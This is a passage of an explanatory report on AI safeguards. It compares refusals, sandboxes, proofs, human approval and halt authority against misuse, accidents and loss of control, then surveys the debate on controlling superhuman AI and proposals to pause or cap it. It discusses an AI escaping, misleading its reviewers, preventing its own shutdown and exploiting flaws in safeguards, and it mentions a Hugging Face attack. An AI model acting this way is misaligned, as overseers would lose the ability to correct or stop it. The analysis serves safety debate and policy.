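The order still holds where the hazard is familiar. If a hospital knows that its agent could overwrite the live dosing tables, it should remove that permission before it pays for a training course. The ranking puts training low, but it puts elimination at the top, and people must decide to eliminate a hazard. That decision by the organisation outranks every technical safeguard in the table, which is easy to miss if the ranking is read as "machines above people".

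### Which safeguards matter for which harm

Each safeguard has more effect on some routes to catastrophe than on others. The ratings below compare the cells within a row, and they are judgements from the evidence in earlier sections, not measurements:

| Safeguard | Misuse | Accident | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Most: they stop or delay attackers | Least: the request is usually innocent | Some: a classifier can block an escape attempt |
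| Permissions and sandboxes | Least: an attacker can set his own | Most: they contain ordinary mistakes | Some: they hold until the AI finds a flaw |
| Narrow mathematical proofs | Least: an attacker can use systems that lack them | Some: they cover errors that the specification rules out | Most: they remove flaws that an agent could exploit |
| Approval by a person | Least: the user approves his own request | Most: the reviewer wants to prevent the harm, and the action can wait | Some: the AI may mislead the reviewer |
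| User training | Least: the user intends the harm | Most: users may catch more errors | Some: staff may recognise warning signs sooner |
| Vetting and monitoring of accounts | Most: they expose repeated attempts | Least: approved users make mistakes too | Some: records can reveal a runaway agent |
| Posture, including authority to halt | Least: an attacker ignores it | Some: it settles what happens when staff are unsure | Most: it limits what an AI can reach and how long it runs |
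| Defences outside the AI, such as DNA screening and software repairs | Most: they work whichever model the attacker used | Least: few accidents pass through them | Some: an escaped agent finds fewer ways in |

User training does more to prevent accidents than to prevent anything else, but even that effect can be small. Giving an AI system a read-only account probably prevents more accidents than any training course.

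Technical and human safeguards should combine best against accidents, because nobody is trying to get around them. If an AI agent drops a decimal point in a prescription, a dose limit and an attentive pharmacist have a good chance of catching the error between them. When the user is deliberately misusing the AI, the human safeguards that matter are the ones other people provide.

Safety proofs and the authority to halt an AI do the most to prevent loss of control. But a proof holds only while its assumptions are true, and the authority to halt helps only if somebody sees the danger in time and the AI can't prevent the shutdown.

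### If AI becomes more capable than people

Some writers believe that no combination of these safeguards would hold against an AI far more capable than its overseers. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people can't fully understand or predict even today's systems, so they have little hope of controlling more capable ones. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American article written before GPT-5, Tamlyn Hunt argues that safeguards can never be certain to work and that a vastly superior intelligence would exploit any hole, however small. He concludes that safety research does harm by encouraging companies to keep building. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stressing that humanity might get only one attempt because nobody could learn from a first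 failure that killed everyone.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, put the question in the form of Swiss cheese. They describe four layers, any one of which could save humanity:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy people.
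- People can reliably detect and disable AI that has such goals.

If each of the four layers had an independent 50% chance of failing, all four would fail about 6% of the time. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has to be far more confident than that in at least one layer, or fairly confident in several that don't tend to fail together. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such confidence is reasonable. They argue that as AI becomes more powerful, oversight would have to become more reliable, and that there are limits to how reliable people can make it.

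Training offers little help in this situation because, unlike the second pharmacist checking a dose, a reviewer would have to check a plan that no human understands. Adding more software checks also helps less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, because one opponent would be looking for a way through all of them.

Critics dispute that imperfect safeguards make disaster almost certain. Jan Leike, then a head of AI safety at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing is perfect in the real world, but that some protection is good enough. Yampolskiy's view is also milder than Hunt's. He thought research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, which he considered better than nothing.

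In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. But Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

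Both sides have to reason about systems that don't exist yet, and the Hugging Face attack offers some evidence for each. OpenAI's agents found flaws that nobody knew about, as the pessimists would expect. But OpenAI also managed to shut down the model behind most of the attack, which would be surprising under Hunt's argument if the model were a truly superior opponent. A small hole is dangerous only if the AI finds it before somebody intervenes. The outcome therefore depends on how far the AI's abilities exceed those of its overseers and how quickly that gap opens, which makes the speed of development a safety question in itself.

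### Calls to slow down or stop

In the hierarchy of controls, not building a dangerous system counts as elimination. By late 2026, even the leaders of AI companies were calling for steps in that direction, though most wanted only a delay. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

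His November sequel proposed a law that, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, would let regulators block training, release or internal use where the risk was unacceptable. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build such models first. He also says self-regulation isn't enough, and his reason is the argument from numbers applied to AI makers instead of users, that one company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

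Anthropic took smaller steps of its own. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and began trying a 14-day wait before using a new leading model to improve later ones. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Whether these delays make anyone safer depends on how Anthropic uses the time.

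On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* accepts part of the pessimists' case, warning that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of ability, and the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

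OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects more fundamentally that nobody has shown intelligence is a quantity. A cap might not need to measure intelligence if it tracked dangerous abilities. But a measure that misses gains from reasoning could let a more dangerous model pass under the same limit.

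Others want a full stop, which follows most directly from the view that no safeguard suffices. The investor Geoff Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, asks developers not to build AI that rapidly improves itself, because nobody knows how to align such systems reliably. He would keep specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, so his proposal counts as substitution in the hierarchy. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

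A ban would remove the need to control a system that nobody understands, but governments would have to enforce it against every company and country able to build one. OpenAI's proposal also depends on wide compliance. Diario TI notes that the proposal gives governments no specific role and doesn't say who would verify the limits or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored them.
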